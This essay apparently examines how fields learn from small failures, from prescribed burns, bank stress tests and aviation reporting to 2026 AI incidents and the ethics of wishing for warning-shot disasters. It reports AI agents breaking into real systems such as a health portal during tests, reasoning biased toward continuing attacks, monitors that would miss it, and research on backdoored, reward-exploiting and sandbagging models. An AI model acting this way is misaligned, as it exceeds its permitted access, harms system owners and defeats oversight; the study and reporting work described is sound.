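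The Australian government also missed a warning when its own systems failed to detect the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

Punishing companies for what they disclose could make this problem worse, just as bonuses for low injury rates can discourage workers from reporting accidents. Anthropic searched its records voluntarily and later received a subpoena. A company that expects penalties for what it finds has a reason to search less carefully, unless the penalty for failing to search or report is heavier.

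### Incident-reporting laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers face fines of up to $1 million per violation.

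The definition is narrow. It covers death or injury from stolen models or loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk such as an attack that kills more than 50 people. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face might count under this last part, but the Medicare break-in almost certainly would not.

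New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours but does not take effect until 1 January 2027. In the European Union, the AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" since August 2025. These include deaths, serious damage to property and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The European Commission gained the power to fine providers in August 2026. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

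If all these deadlines had applied to the Medicare case and started on 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 15 August under New York's rule, 17 August under the European code and 27 August under California's, instead of 10 September. But none would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI found the break-in, because the deadlines start only when a developer knows about an incident. The reports also go to regulators, who may not pass them on to the owner of the hacked system. A law would have helped Australia only if it covered break-ins that hurt nobody and required developers to search for them and tell the system's owner directly.

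### What AI accidents can teach

Real failures can show engineers what they forgot to test. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. This suggests agents are more likely to break rules when a task seems impossible. OpenAI now rewards models for recognising broken tasks and stopping safely, and Anthropic tells testers to check that each task has a solution.

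Anthropic also studied its accidents through experiments. It deliberately trained a model on 80 sets of tasks that allowed cheating, and this model attacked outside systems in simulations. The same model before that training, and several released models, misbehaved less. In another simulation, based on one of the real break-ins, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. Anthropic's earlier tests had not included any similar situation.

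Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want governments to halt the development of more powerful AI, doubt that such lessons will be enough. In *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare AI companies with NASA after a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967. NASA's engineers understood every part of the spacecraft, so they could trace the probable causes of the fire and fix them. AI developers cannot trace faults this way and instead retrain a model until the bad behaviour becomes rare.

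Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a superintelligent system would not make a clumsy mistake and leave people time to recover. Any accident that people survive and learn from will therefore probably come from a much weaker system, and it may teach the wrong lesson. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, companies might argue that they must quickly build better AI to defend against pandemics. Yudkowsky and Soares think a shock can still lead to useful action, but mainly if people in government have already prepared a response, so they advise against waiting for a minor catastrophe.

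The 2026 incidents support part of this argument. In July Anthropic described the break-ins by its models as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models had said they believed the targets were simulated. It was somewhat reassured that its newest model had stopped once it recognised a real target. By September Anthropic had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards continuing the task. When researchers reran the newest model from points in the same test, it usually kept attacking, so its decision to stop may have been luck. Anyone who relied on the July account might have fixed the network settings and trusted newer models too much.

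However, Anthropic corrected this lesson through further research, without another accident. Developers also identified conditions that contributed to the behaviour and tested some of them, which went well beyond retraining until it became rare. They still achieved less than NASA, because Anthropic could not find a single root cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning.

The incidents cannot show whether these lessons will apply to much more capable systems, and some of the repairs already have limits. One set of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in because the model's reasoning would have led them to classify the targets as simulated. A stronger model might mislead monitors more often. OpenAI's clearer rules about who must respond to an alert and who can stop a run depend less on how a particular model works, but they help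 only if a dangerous model gives some sign before it does serious harm.

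## Controlled burns, stress tests and other deliberate small failures

Anthropic corrected its mistaken account of the 2026 break-ins by running experiments rather than waiting for another accident. People in other fields have also found ways to get some of the benefits of small accidents deliberately and with less harm, which gives them an alternative to either suppressing accidents or suffering them. A small accident can reduce a hazard that has built up, give a warning or pressure people to make repairs. Most substitutes do one of these well, but few create much pressure for repairs.

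### Prescribed burning

A prescribed burn is a fire that land managers light to remove fuel, as a mild wildfire would have. GAO's *Fully Following Leading Practices for Agency Reforms Would Strengthen Prescribed Fire Program* (2024), a federal audit office report, describes the US Forest Service's procedure. A "burn boss" writes a plan that sets limits on temperature, wind and humidity, and lists the crews and equipment to call on if the fire spreads. Another burn boss reviews the plan and a forest manager approves it. On the day of the burn, the crew checks the forecast and lights a small test fire. If the test fire behaves as predicted in the plan, they burn the litter and undergrowth over several acres or more.

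There is strong evidence that burning makes later fires in western conifer forests less severe. Davis, Peeler and colleagues (2024) combined 40 studies that compared treated and untreated land after a wildfire in *A meta-analysis of thinning, prescribed fire, and wildfire effects*. The wildfires were 62% to 72% less severe where crews had burned the fuel, whether or not they had thinned the trees first. Thinning alone reduced severity by less. The benefit fell by more than half after ten years, so crews have to repeat the treatment. The meta-analysis did not cover how far fires spread, so burning may do less to reduce the area burned.

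Two wildfires in 2020 and 2021 killed thousands of California's giant sequoias. *Prescribed Burns Saved Thousands of Giant Sequoias* (Kerlin, 2026) reports a study that used the different fire histories of neighbouring trees to estimate that about 1,900 more would have died without earlier burns. A burn in the previous decade cut a tree's odds of dying by about 77%. SciTechDaily's *Fighting Fire With Fire Could Save Giant Sequoias* describes the treated trees as nearly four times as likely to survive, but this confuses odds with probabilities. If 40% of untreated trees died, a 77% cut in the odds would lower the death rate to about 13%, and the chance of survival would rise from 60% to 87%.

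Prescribed burns also make smoke. Iván Higuera-Mendieta and Marshall Burke found in 20 years of California satellite data that the risk of a very severe fire drops by 92% right after a mild one. They estimate that burning about four times as much land as California does now would raise smoke pollution at first, but reduce it on balance as early as the fourth year (Stanford, 2026). Ham notes in *Low-severity fires can save on smoke pollution over decades* that the researchers used mild fires as a proxy for prescribed burns. Land where a fire stayed mild may have been less dangerous to begin with.

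Kelp, Burke and colleagues (2025) found smaller benefits in *Effect of recent prescribed burning and land management on wildfire burn severity*. Severity was 16% lower on treated land, and total smoke, including smoke from the prescribed burns, was 14% lower. The treatments worked less well near houses. Another paper, *Prescribed fire generally does not reduce net smoke emissions*, disputes the benefit for smoke.

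### Escapes and the Hermits Peak fire

The Forest Service lights about 4,500 prescribed burns a year and estimates that about seven escape. GAO counted only 43 escapes among almost 50,000 burns between 2012 and 2021. By either figure, fewer than one burn in 600 escapes.

Even a few escaped burns can do enormous damage. On 6 April 2022, a crew in New Mexico judged its test fire a success at 12:34 p.m. and went ahead with the burn. About four hours later, the Forest Service declared it a wildfire, later known as Hermits Peak. Two weeks later, another wildfire started from piles of wood that a crew had burned in January, according to the Wildland Fire Lessons Learned Center's *Gallinas Canyon Pile Prescribed Burn Declared Wildfire Review 2022*. The January fire had smouldered underground through several snowstorms. The two wildfires merged, burned more than 340,000 acres and destroyed at least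 160 homes.

The Hermits Peak crew followed its approved plan, but the U.S. Forest Service's *Gallinas-Las Dispensas Prescribed Fire Declared Wildfire Review* (2022) found that conditions were much drier than the crew recognised, and that earlier thinning had left extra fuel on the ground. Managers also wanted to catch up after two years of delays. New Mexico's governor complained that officials had repeatedly re-approved a plan several years old without adjusting it for drought.

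Congress later set aside about $5.45 billion to compensate the victims. The Forest Service burns about 1.3 million acres a year, so one such fire every ten years would add about $420 to the cost of each acre burned. One every 50 years would add about $84.

These sums are large compared with the benefits researchers have measured. The Los Angeles Times opinion article *Shift the wildfire spending to damage prevention, not just reaction* (2026) cites a study of nearly 300 wildfires that reached land the Forest Service had burned or thinned. Each dollar of treatment saved about $3.75, and the treatments prevented $2.8 billion in losses. The compensation for the two burns that escaped and merged in 2022 was almost twice that amount. Some of the New Mexico forest might have burned in a later wildfire anyway, and burning can still save more than it costs if such disasters are very rare. But the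 low rate of escapes does not show that it does, because most of the expected loss comes from the few worst escapes.

### The fall in burning

The Forest Service burned over 1.6 million acres in both 2023 and 2024, but only about 900,000 in 2025, according to *Trump administration falls behind on wildfire prevention with risky fire season ahead* (Sommer, 2026). The agency said staff had been busy fighting wildfires and that Hurricane Helene had left too much fuel in the Southeast to burn safely. But burning also fell in several states the hurricane had not affected, and the agency had lost 16% of its workforce.

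Whether burning fell further in 2026 is less clear. Eisner (2026), in *New burn bans and Trump's battle with immigration and DEI are impacting*, expected a low total because the Interior Department had restricted burns during the fire season and many local groups were still waiting for federal grants to carry them out. But the Forest Service's tracker already showed more than 1 million acres by mid-May, which exceeds Sommer's figure for all of 2025, although the two counts may not cover the same months.

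A wildfire can arrive before a planned burn is carried out. In 2020 researchers began planning a burn in the Teakettle Experimental Forest in California, which had not had a major fire since 1865. They raised more than $5 million, but the Forest Service's environmental reviews were slow. In August 2025 a wildfire burned the whole forest in a day and killed many of the old pines. A prescribed burn removes fuel as a small wildfire would, but it creates little pressure to carry out the next one. In a bad fire season, the crews who would set prescribed burns have to fight wildfires instead.

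### Bank stress tests

A stress test replaces the warning that a small banking crisis would give. Each year the Federal Reserve invents a severe recession and estimates what every large bank would lose. In the 2025 scenario, unemployment rose to 10% and house prices fell by 33%. Suppose a bank's capital equals 12% of its risk-weighted assets. If its losses in the scenario were 7% of those assets and its earnings were 3%, its capital would fall to 8%. The Federal Reserve uses the size of that fall to set how much capital the bank must hold, so the test also puts pressure on the bank.

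The first American stress test, in 2009, found that ten of 19 banks needed $75 billion more capital between them. Stavros Peristiani, Donald Morgan and Vanessa Savino studied how share prices reacted and found that investors had mostly worked out which banks would fall short, but not by how much. Investors learned the size of the shortfalls from the test, and the shares of banks with unexpectedly large ones fell.

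Banks also adapt to stress tests. Paul Glasserman and Gowtham Tangirala found in 2015 that a bank's estimated losses in one test were a good guide to its losses in the next. Marcia Millon Cornett and colleagues found that tested banks raised their capital ratios more than other banks in the quarter when a test began, then let them fall again.

In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed publishing its stress test models and asking for comments on its scenarios before using them. Banks can reasonably ask to know the rules that determine how much capital they must hold. But Michael Barr, a governor who opposed the proposal, warned that it would make the test easier to game. AI developers avoid a similar problem when they keep some tests out of training.

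### Deliberate faults in software

For more than a decade Netflix has used a program called Chaos Monkey, which shuts down random servers in its live service during working hours. The shutdowns reveal which parts of the service cannot survive the loss of a server, at a time when engineers are at work to fix them. Because engineers know the shutdowns will continue, they also have a reason to design the service to withstand them.

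For riskier faults, Netflix limits the number of customers exposed. Engineers might send 1% of traffic to a copy of the service with the fault and another 1% to a copy without it, then compare how many customers manage to start a video. If far fewer succeed on the faulty copy, software ends the experiment. Even a fault that kept a fifth of its group from starting a video would affect only 0.2% of all customers.

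In September 2014, Amazon had to restart many of the servers that Netflix rented. Netflix reported that 218 of its more than 2,700 database servers restarted, that 22 never came back, and that customers noticed nothing. Nobody knows how the company would have coped if it had not already been shutting down its own servers on purpose to prepare for failures.

On Christmas Eve 2012, Netflix failed for hours because an Amazon engineer accidentally deleted data from the system that spreads traffic across servers. Chaos Monkey, which shuts down servers at random, had prepared Netflix for dead servers but not for a failure in that system. The company later began to rehearse the loss of an entire region, so it still needed a real failure to improve its artificial ones. The method also depends on being able to restart a server within minutes, so a refinery could not copy it by setting off random leaks.

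### Confidential reporting in aviation

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early and hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but other airlines did not hear about it.

The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975. Few pilots wanted to admit mistakes to the agency that could punish them, so the following year NASA began collecting the reports and removing names. It has since received more than 2 million reports.

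Pilots also get limited immunity. If pilots report an accidental violation within ten days, the FAA will normally not fine them or suspend their licences, even if it learns of the violation from someone else. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or pilots with a recent violation.

Suppose a pilot has made a mistake that would earn a 60-day suspension, and there is a 10% chance that the FAA will find out. If he stays silent, he loses six days on average. If he sends the regulator a signed report without immunity, he loses all 60. With immunity, he loses none by reporting, so a pilot who cares only about his own career has a reason to report.

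This system provides warnings but does not ensure that anyone acts on them. On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators found records of 15,214 occasions in just over three years when a helicopter and an airliner had come fairly close near the airport. On 85 of those occasions, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The FAA had this information before the collision but closed the helicopter route only afterwards.

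### Vaccination and fading fear

The measles vaccine contains a weakened virus, which prompts the immune system to develop protection against measles without causing the disease. Vaccination also reduces a stored hazard, because without it the number of children who could catch measles would grow between outbreaks. But parents then stop seeing children sick with measles, and that sight may be part of what persuades them to vaccinate.

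In a population with no immunity, one person with measles infects roughly 15 others. An outbreak shrinks only if fewer than one person in 15 is susceptible, so about 93% must be immune. Two doses of vaccine protect about 97% of people, so about 96% need to have had them. Among American children starting school, coverage fell from 95.2% in 2019–20 to 92.5% in 2024–25. If the whole population had those coverage rates and mixed evenly, the number of people each case infects would have risen from about 1.15 to 1.54. In reality, outbreaks mostly hit communities with much lower coverage.

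The United States had more than 2,200 measles cases in 2025, the most in over 30 years, and three deaths. It recorded over 900 more cases by mid-February 2026.

Some evidence suggests that fear of a disease sustains vaccination. In Britain in the 1970s, when few parents had seen a child die of whooping cough, reports of brain damage from the vaccine cut coverage from about 80% to about 30%. Coverage recovered after large epidemics. During the 2025 measles outbreak, New Mexico gave roughly twice as many measles vaccinations as it had a year earlier. But a whooping cough epidemic in Washington State in 2012 did not significantly increase vaccination among infants.

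Measles stopped spreading continuously in the United States in 2000, and measles vaccination coverage then stayed near 95% for almost 20 years, although few parents ever saw a case. Coverage fell only after the COVID-19 pandemic, which disrupted visits to doctors and made vaccines a political issue, so fading fear of the disease is a poor explanation for the decline.

The share of children exempted from school vaccine rules rose from about 2.5% to 3.6%, which could account for about 1.1 points of the 2.7-point fall in coverage. Missed appointments and missing paperwork may explain much of the rest. Parents who have never seen measles may be easier to persuade that the vaccine is more dangerous than the disease, but this seems to be at most a contributing cause of the fall.

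School vaccine requirements can maintain the pressure on parents to vaccinate their children without an epidemic. California ended personal belief exemptions after a measles outbreak that began at Disneyland in December 2014. In the first school year under the new law, the share of new pupils with all their required vaccines rose from 92.8% to 95.6%.

### AI models with planted faults

AI researchers can train a model to have a particular fault, then check whether they can detect it with their tests and remove it with their training. In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic described models that wrote secure programs when told the year was 2023 and added security holes when told it was 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove the fault. Training a model against prompts that provoked bad behaviour sometimes taught it to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid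 the fault better. The experiment gave developers a warning before anyone had found such a fault in a released model.

Planted faults also let auditors practise. In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues reported that they had trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data found the fault. The fourth could only talk to the model and did not find it. Outside assessors who can only talk to a model may therefore miss faults that they could find with more access.

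In an exercise that the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025, however, auditors could not reliably pick out models trained to underperform on purpose. The method's main weakness is that a planted fault may be easier or harder to find than one that arises by itself. Success in these exercises therefore justifies some confidence, but it does not measure how many natural faults auditors would catch.

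### The limits of planned failures

People can only rehearse failures they have thought of. Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023 after interest rates rose, but in the Federal Reserve's main stress-test scenarios for 2022 and 2023, short-term rates stayed low or fell. The bank was not yet subject to the test, and might have passed if it had been. Some regulators also require reverse stress tests, in which a bank starts from its own failure and works out what could have caused it. This helps to uncover scenarios that nobody would otherwise have considered.

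A test can also cause the accident it is supposed to prevent. At Chernobyl in 1986, operators were checking whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps during a blackout. They ran the reactor at an unstable low power with some safety systems switched off, and it exploded. In 2026, AI agents being tested on their hacking skills broke into real companies. Before running a test, its organisers need to work out how much damage it could do if containment failed. Netflix limits the potential damage from its tests by limiting the number of customers exposed.

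Even a realistic rehearsal may not frighten anyone into acting. In July 2004, officials in Louisiana simulated a hurricane, called Pam, that flooded New Orleans and killed more than 60,000 people. A shortage of money delayed some of the follow-up work, and much of it was unfinished when Hurricane Katrina flooded the city 13 months later. By contrast, a bank that does badly in a stress test has to hold more capital, even if nobody there expects a crisis.

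## Hoping for, allowing or causing an instructive disaster

Rehearsals often fail to frighten anyone into acting, so some people who expect a catastrophe have wondered whether a smaller disaster would do more good. An instructive disaster is a harmful event valued because it might teach people to avoid a larger one. In debates on AI, people often call it a warning shot. They disagree about whether one would help and whether anyone may wish for one, let one happen or cause one.

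### Six attitudes and acts

Suppose that an engineer looks after a country's old dams. She thinks a large one will eventually burst above a city, but parliament refuses to pay for repairs. She could take any of six positions on the failure of a small dam above a village:

| Attitude or act | What the engineer thinks or does |
|---|---|
| Being glad afterwards | The dam burst and killed 20 people, and she is glad that parliament then paid for repairs elsewhere |
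| Hoping that a disaster will teach, if it comes | She hopes that if the dam bursts, parliament will at least pay for repairs |
| Hoping that a disaster comes | She hopes that the dam will burst, so that parliament will pay |
| Not preventing it because resources are needed elsewhere | Two dams are cracking, and she sends her only crew to the larger one |
| Not preventing it so that it will teach | Her crew is free, but she keeps it at the depot so that the deaths will persuade parliament |
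| Causing it | She weakens the dam herself |

All six can rest on the belief that a disaster will do some good, and that belief is sometimes true. In 1937 a badly made medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed more than 100 Americans, many of them children. The next year Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. Someone can be glad of that law and still wish Congress had passed it without the deaths.

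It is just as innocent to hope that people will learn from a disaster if one happens, since otherwise people would die and nobody would learn anything. This hope can also lead to useful work. Supporters of a stricter drug law had been promoting a bill since 1933, so Congress had one ready to pass when the deaths made reform popular. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's suggestion to use AI accidents to win a ban is similar, because someone can plan to use an accident while doing everything possible to prevent it.

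People disagree much more about hoping that a disaster comes, and about letting one happen for the sake of the lesson.

### Catastrophe as a teacher

Several European writers have argued that people can learn from catastrophes, though they seldom wished for one. The Swiss writer Denis de Rougemont came closest in 1977, in a book against nuclear power and the nation-state. He wrote that he felt a series of catastrophes coming, which people were diligently but unknowingly organising. If they were "big enough to wake the world, not big enough to crush everything", he would call them pedagogical. He thought nothing else could overcome people's inertia or journalists' habit of dismissing warnings about any danger that made money.

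De Rougemont predicted these catastrophes and said which of them would be useful, which is different from hoping for them. *Régions, écologie*, a study of his politics, also describes remedies he proposed that needed no disaster, such as independent expert advice on nuclear power and more power for regions. A 1985 interview with him had a title that means "Please God that I am a false prophet".

His claim that only catastrophes can overcome inertia is too strong. In 1987 governments agreed to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, after scientists had found a hole in it over Antarctica. The hole was an alarming warning, but governments acted without waiting for mass deaths.

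The German philosopher Hans Jonas wanted people to learn from disasters they had only imagined. *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) argues that people should deliberately picture the distant harm their technology might do, because fear of losing something shows them how much they value it. Jonas also held that no one may endanger the conditions for humanity's indefinite survival. In his view, prophets of doom speak to prevent the disasters they predict, so it is unfair to mock them when those disasters do not happen.

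Peter Sloterdijk, another German philosopher, raised the question more provocatively in *Eurotaoismus* (1989), which has a chapter whose title means "How much catastrophe does man need?" In the preface he describes a world drifting ever faster towards catastrophe, with people taking part as both perpetrators and victims. *Panic Civilization* (Sloterdijk, 2019) calls today's alternative groups "the children of catastrophe" and credits them with an expert eye for the possibilities in the catastrophes around them. He thinks they may be the first people to face a possible apocalypse without hysteria. This describes how living under a threat has shaped people, without implying that they need the threat to come true.

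The sociologist Ulrich Beck developed the idea furthest. In *Emancipatory catastrophism* (2014), he argued that global dangers such as climate change have "positive side effects". In his account, the expectation of a catastrophe violates norms that people hold sacred. This causes an anthropological shock, which changes how they see the world. A "social catharsis" follows, in which they connect problems they had kept apart and form new ideas of justice.

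Beck's main example is Hurricane Katrina, which killed more than 1,000 people. Researchers had already documented that some groups were more vulnerable to floods than others, but according to Beck, nobody had treated flooding as a question of environmental justice. After Katrina, academics and activists connected flooding with the history of American racism, and researchers began to study flood risk in other countries in the same way.

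However, Beck insisted that a disaster does not produce this catharsis automatically. Activists and others have to do "cultural work" to establish what the threat is, who the victims are, who is responsible and what everyone should do. His evidence consists mostly of new ways of talking and writing about floods. He does not show that these changes have saved lives, or that the same people needed the hurricane to make the connection.

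People can also draw different lessons from the same fear. Asayama (2014), in *Catastrophism toward opening up or closing down*, contrasts Beck's hopeful version with an apocalyptic one that encourages engineering the Earth's climate as a technical fix for climate change. Fear of disaster might therefore lead to a programme to dim the sun rather than to the reform of capitalism that some hoped for. Levy (2016), in *Cosmopolitanizing Catastrophism*, suggests replacing "emancipatory" with "cosmopolitan", which does not promise that anyone will be freed.

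### Whether a hope can be wrong

*The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* attacks people who hope for an AI disaster, calling the hope callous and a distraction from their real task of preventing disasters. It adds that campaigners should be explaining the danger now anyway, since a disaster teaches little to people who are unprepared for it.

The essay describes a hypothetical AI system that kills several thousand intensive care patients because it has decided their deaths would minimise costs and suffering. The first hospitals affected blame a power cut or a faulty software update. Some families suspect murder. By the time investigators find the true cause, most of the public has lost interest, and others have started to argue about whether doctors should have kept the patients alive. The next such event then seems less shocking. The scenario is fictional, but it is a plausible account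 of how thousands of people could die without anyone learning much.

One reader replied that people could instead hope for windows of opportunity, moments when politicians and the public are unusually willing to listen, for whatever reason. They could prepare by drafting policies and getting to know officials. This is better, because such a moment need not involve any deaths. The release of ChatGPT in 2022, for example, got governments interested in AI without a disaster. But someone who is convinced that only mass deaths will open such a window is still hoping for mass deaths.

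A hope that has no effect is less clearly wrong. Suppose a retired engineer far from any dam secretly hopes that a small one will burst. She is right to prefer a small disaster that leads to repairs over a much larger one later. Her mistake is to leave out a better outcome, in which parliament pays for the repairs and no dam bursts. If that outcome is possible, she should hope for it instead.

A consequentialist, who judges everything by its results, would say that a hope without results cannot be wrong. Other philosophers think that attitudes can be good or bad in themselves. Thomas Hurka argued in 2001 that it is bad to love something evil for its own sake, such as another person's pain, even if it never leads to action. But the retired engineer does not love the deaths for their own sake. If she would gladly have the repairs without them, her hope is much less objectionable than malice.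 Her hope is worse if she would be disappointed to hear that the villagers had escaped.

In practice, few hopes are as isolated as hers. An engineer who still inspects dams may take a crack less seriously if part of her wants the dam to fail. A campaigner who wants an AI disaster may exaggerate small incidents, and people who find out what he wants will trust his warnings less. Anyone who works on safety therefore has good reason to avoid such hopes, even if a private hope wrongs nobody.

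### Using people as a means

If an engineer leaves her crew at the depot and the dam breaks, she has allowed the break rather than caused it. Many philosophers think this difference matters because they think killing someone is usually worse than letting someone die. In 1967 the British philosopher Philippa Foot compared two ways of saving five people. In one, a doctor has a scarce drug and can use all of it on one patient or divide it among five others. In the other, he can save five people only by killing someone and making a serum from the body. Either way one person dies and five live, yet most people think he may divide the drug but not kill for the serum. Foot explained this by arguing that our duty not to harm people is usually stricter than our duty to help them.

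Causing a disaster is wrong under this distinction, but the engineer who keeps her crew at the depot is not excused either, because her job is to stop the dam from bursting and the villagers rely on her to do it. A lifeguard who watches a swimmer drown is likewise at fault, even though he did not push her in.

Her reason for doing nothing also matters. The American philosopher Warren Quinn showed this in 1989 with a pair of cases that almost exactly match instructive disasters. In one, doctors short of resources treat the patients who are easiest to cure and leave the most stubborn cases untreated. In the other, they leave the stubborn cases untreated to learn more about the disease. Quinn supposed that both choices would do equal good in the long run and that none of the untreated patients had consented. Most people still find it much worse to leave patients untreated in order to study them.

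Quinn explained this through a version of the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harm someone intends, as an end or a means, is harder to justify than harm they only foresee. Doctors who ration treatment could carry out their plan just as well if the untreated patients recovered by themselves or had never fallen ill. The doctors who want to study the disease need those patients to stay ill, so they use them as material for their project.

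The same test distinguishes triage from withholding a rescue. If an engineer sends her only crew to the larger of two dams and the villagers below the smaller one escape anyway, her plan has gone better than she expected. But if she keeps an idle crew at the depot so that deaths will persuade parliament, the villagers' escape ruins her plan. She is using the villagers to send a message only in the second case, even if the same number of people die in both.

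She might object that she needs the news reports rather than the deaths, because parliament would respond in the same way if journalists falsely reported that 20 people had drowned. Philosophers have long argued about how to answer this kind of excuse. Quinn answered that it fails even if she doesn't intend the deaths, because she deliberately involves the villagers in her plan, without their consent, in a way that she knows will harm them.

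Something close to Quinn's second case happened in and around Tuskegee, Alabama. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service observed about 400 Black men with syphilis there to see how the disease progressed without treatment. Researchers misled the men about their condition and kept penicillin from them after it became the standard treatment in the 1940s. After a journalist exposed the study in 1972, Congress passed a law to protect research participants. People can welcome that law without thinking better of the study.

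Most ways of tolerating small accidents do not use anyone in this way. A forest manager who lets a remote fire burn wants it to remove fuel, which it would do just as well with nobody in the forest. A government that lets a bank's shareholders lose their money does use the loss to deter others, but the shareholders accepted that risk in return for profit. Engineers who learn from a wreck don't need anyone to have died in it. Of the reasons for tolerating small accidents, only the hope that shock will create pressure usually depends on people getting hurt.

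Another American philosopher, Frances Kamm, made a further distinction that helps with new technologies. She argued that someone can act because an effect will follow without acting in order to produce it. Her example is a host who wants to give a party but does not want to clean up alone. He expects his guests to have fun, feel indebted to him and help clean up. He would not give the party otherwise, but he does not give it in order to make them feel indebted.

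A government may open a new kind of railway even though it expects a few early accidents. It accepts the risk partly because investigators will learn from the accidents and make the railway safer, but it wants the trains to run and tries to prevent every accident. It loses nothing if none happens. By contrast, someone who leaves a known fault in the brakes so that a crash will teach the public intends the crash.

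### The consequentialist answer

Consequentialists generally reject these distinctions, or accept them only as useful rules of thumb. On their view, the villagers' deaths are equally bad whether the engineer used them or merely failed to reach them. They think that if letting 20 people drown is the only way to save 2,000 in the city, she should let them drown, and if causing the failure is the only way, she should cause it.

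But consequentialists also have strong reasons to be careful. The engineer can be certain the villagers are in danger, while the benefit depends on a long series of guesses about how journalists, voters and parliament will react. She may overestimate the benefit because a disaster would prove her warnings right. If people learn that engineers sometimes let dams burst on purpose, they may stop trusting engineers who tell them a dam is safe or that they must leave at once. Many consequentialists recommend a firm rule against such acts because people who judge each case separately will make too many mistakes.

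The case for allowing a disaster also depends on the alternatives. Suppose the engineer could save the village at the last minute and then publish photographs of the cracks, with a map of the houses that would have flooded. If this achieved 80% of what the deaths would have, the deaths would add only the other 20%. Planned tests and drills can sometimes provide part of the lesson too.

### Ten thousand deaths against eight billion

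The argument for letting a disaster happen is much harder to dismiss when it might prevent the death of everyone alive. Suppose a disaster would kill 10,000 people, and that the lesson would reduce the chance of a later catastrophe that kills all 8 billion. Counting only expected deaths, the disaster breaks even if it lowers that chance by

10,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 0.00000125

or 1.25 in a million. This is the earlier break-even test in reverse, with the small disaster as the cost and a lower chance of the large one as the benefit.

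The threshold is even lower if future generations count. If human extinction would also prevent 792 billion people from being born, and each of those lives counts as much as one today, the total loss is 800 billion lives. The disaster then breaks even at 1.25 in 100 million. Philosophers disagree about whether never being born counts as a loss, but the threshold is tiny even if future lives are excluded.

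The option of a last-minute rescue would raise the reduction in extinction risk needed to justify letting the 10,000 people die. If saving them and publicising the danger would achieve 80% of the lesson, letting them die would add only the remaining 20%. That 20% must lower the chance of extinction by at least 1.25 in a million, so the whole lesson must lower it by at least 6.25 in a million.

The arithmetic is correct, but the argument is dangerously easy to use. Nobody can measure a change of one in a million in the risk of human extinction, so anyone who wants to let a disaster happen can claim it would lower the risk by that much, and nobody could disprove it. The same reasoning would permit a murder that lowered the risk by more than one in 8 billion, so it could be used to justify almost any politically motivated crime.

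An equally small chance of making matters worse reverses the result. Suppose the disaster would lower the chance of extinction by 2 in a million by leading to better laws, but raise it by 2 in a million by causing panic and conflict. It would then kill 10,000 people and leave the chance of extinction unchanged.

Realistic uncertainty is far larger than this. Suppose a disaster that kills 10,000 people will also change the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, or 8 million expected deaths, but nobody knows in which direction. If there is a 50.1% chance that it lowers the risk and a 49.9% chance that it raises it, the change in risk saves 16,000 lives on average, so letting the disaster happen saves a net 6,000. If the percentages are reversed, the change in risk causes 16,000 deaths on average, in addition to the 10,000. The decision depends on a difference of a fifth of a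 percentage point in a guess about how the whole world will react.

Small changes in the risk of extinction still matter. The same calculation is a good reason to spend money on research or inspections that might lower the risk slightly, because if they turn out to be useless, the main loss is money. But a guess that could easily be wrong about whether the risk would rise or fall is not enough to justify allowing 10,000 preventable deaths.

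### Disasters that increase later risks

An instructive disaster could go wrong by becoming what the philosopher Toby Ord calls an "existential risk factor". In *The Precipice* (2020), he uses the term for something that makes human extinction or the permanent collapse of civilisation more likely without directly causing either. His main example is war between great powers, which could lead countries to develop new weapons quickly and stop cooperating against other dangers. He guessed that at least a tenth of the existential risk over the next century comes from the possibility of such a war.

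A disaster could easily be an existential risk factor, although someone who hopes for an instructive one assumes that it would lower the risk. If an AI system killed thousands of people, governments might agree to limit such systems, but they might also suspect a foreign attack or decide that they urgently need more powerful AI for their own defence. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed almost 3,000 people and led to better airport security, but they also helped the US government win support for invading Iraq, which had not been involved.

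The COVID-19 pandemic was a far larger shock than most people would dare to hope for. The World Health Organization estimated that it had caused about 15 million deaths by the end of 2021. Scientists learned from it how to produce a vaccine within a year, and in May 2025 the organisation's members adopted an agreement on preparing for pandemics. But by then the United States had announced that it would leave the organisation, and in August 2025 its government cancelled about $500 million of work on mRNA vaccines, the kind that had been ready first. If a disaster on that scale could leave a rich country less willing to prepare in some ways, we cannot rely on a much smaller one to make countries more willing.

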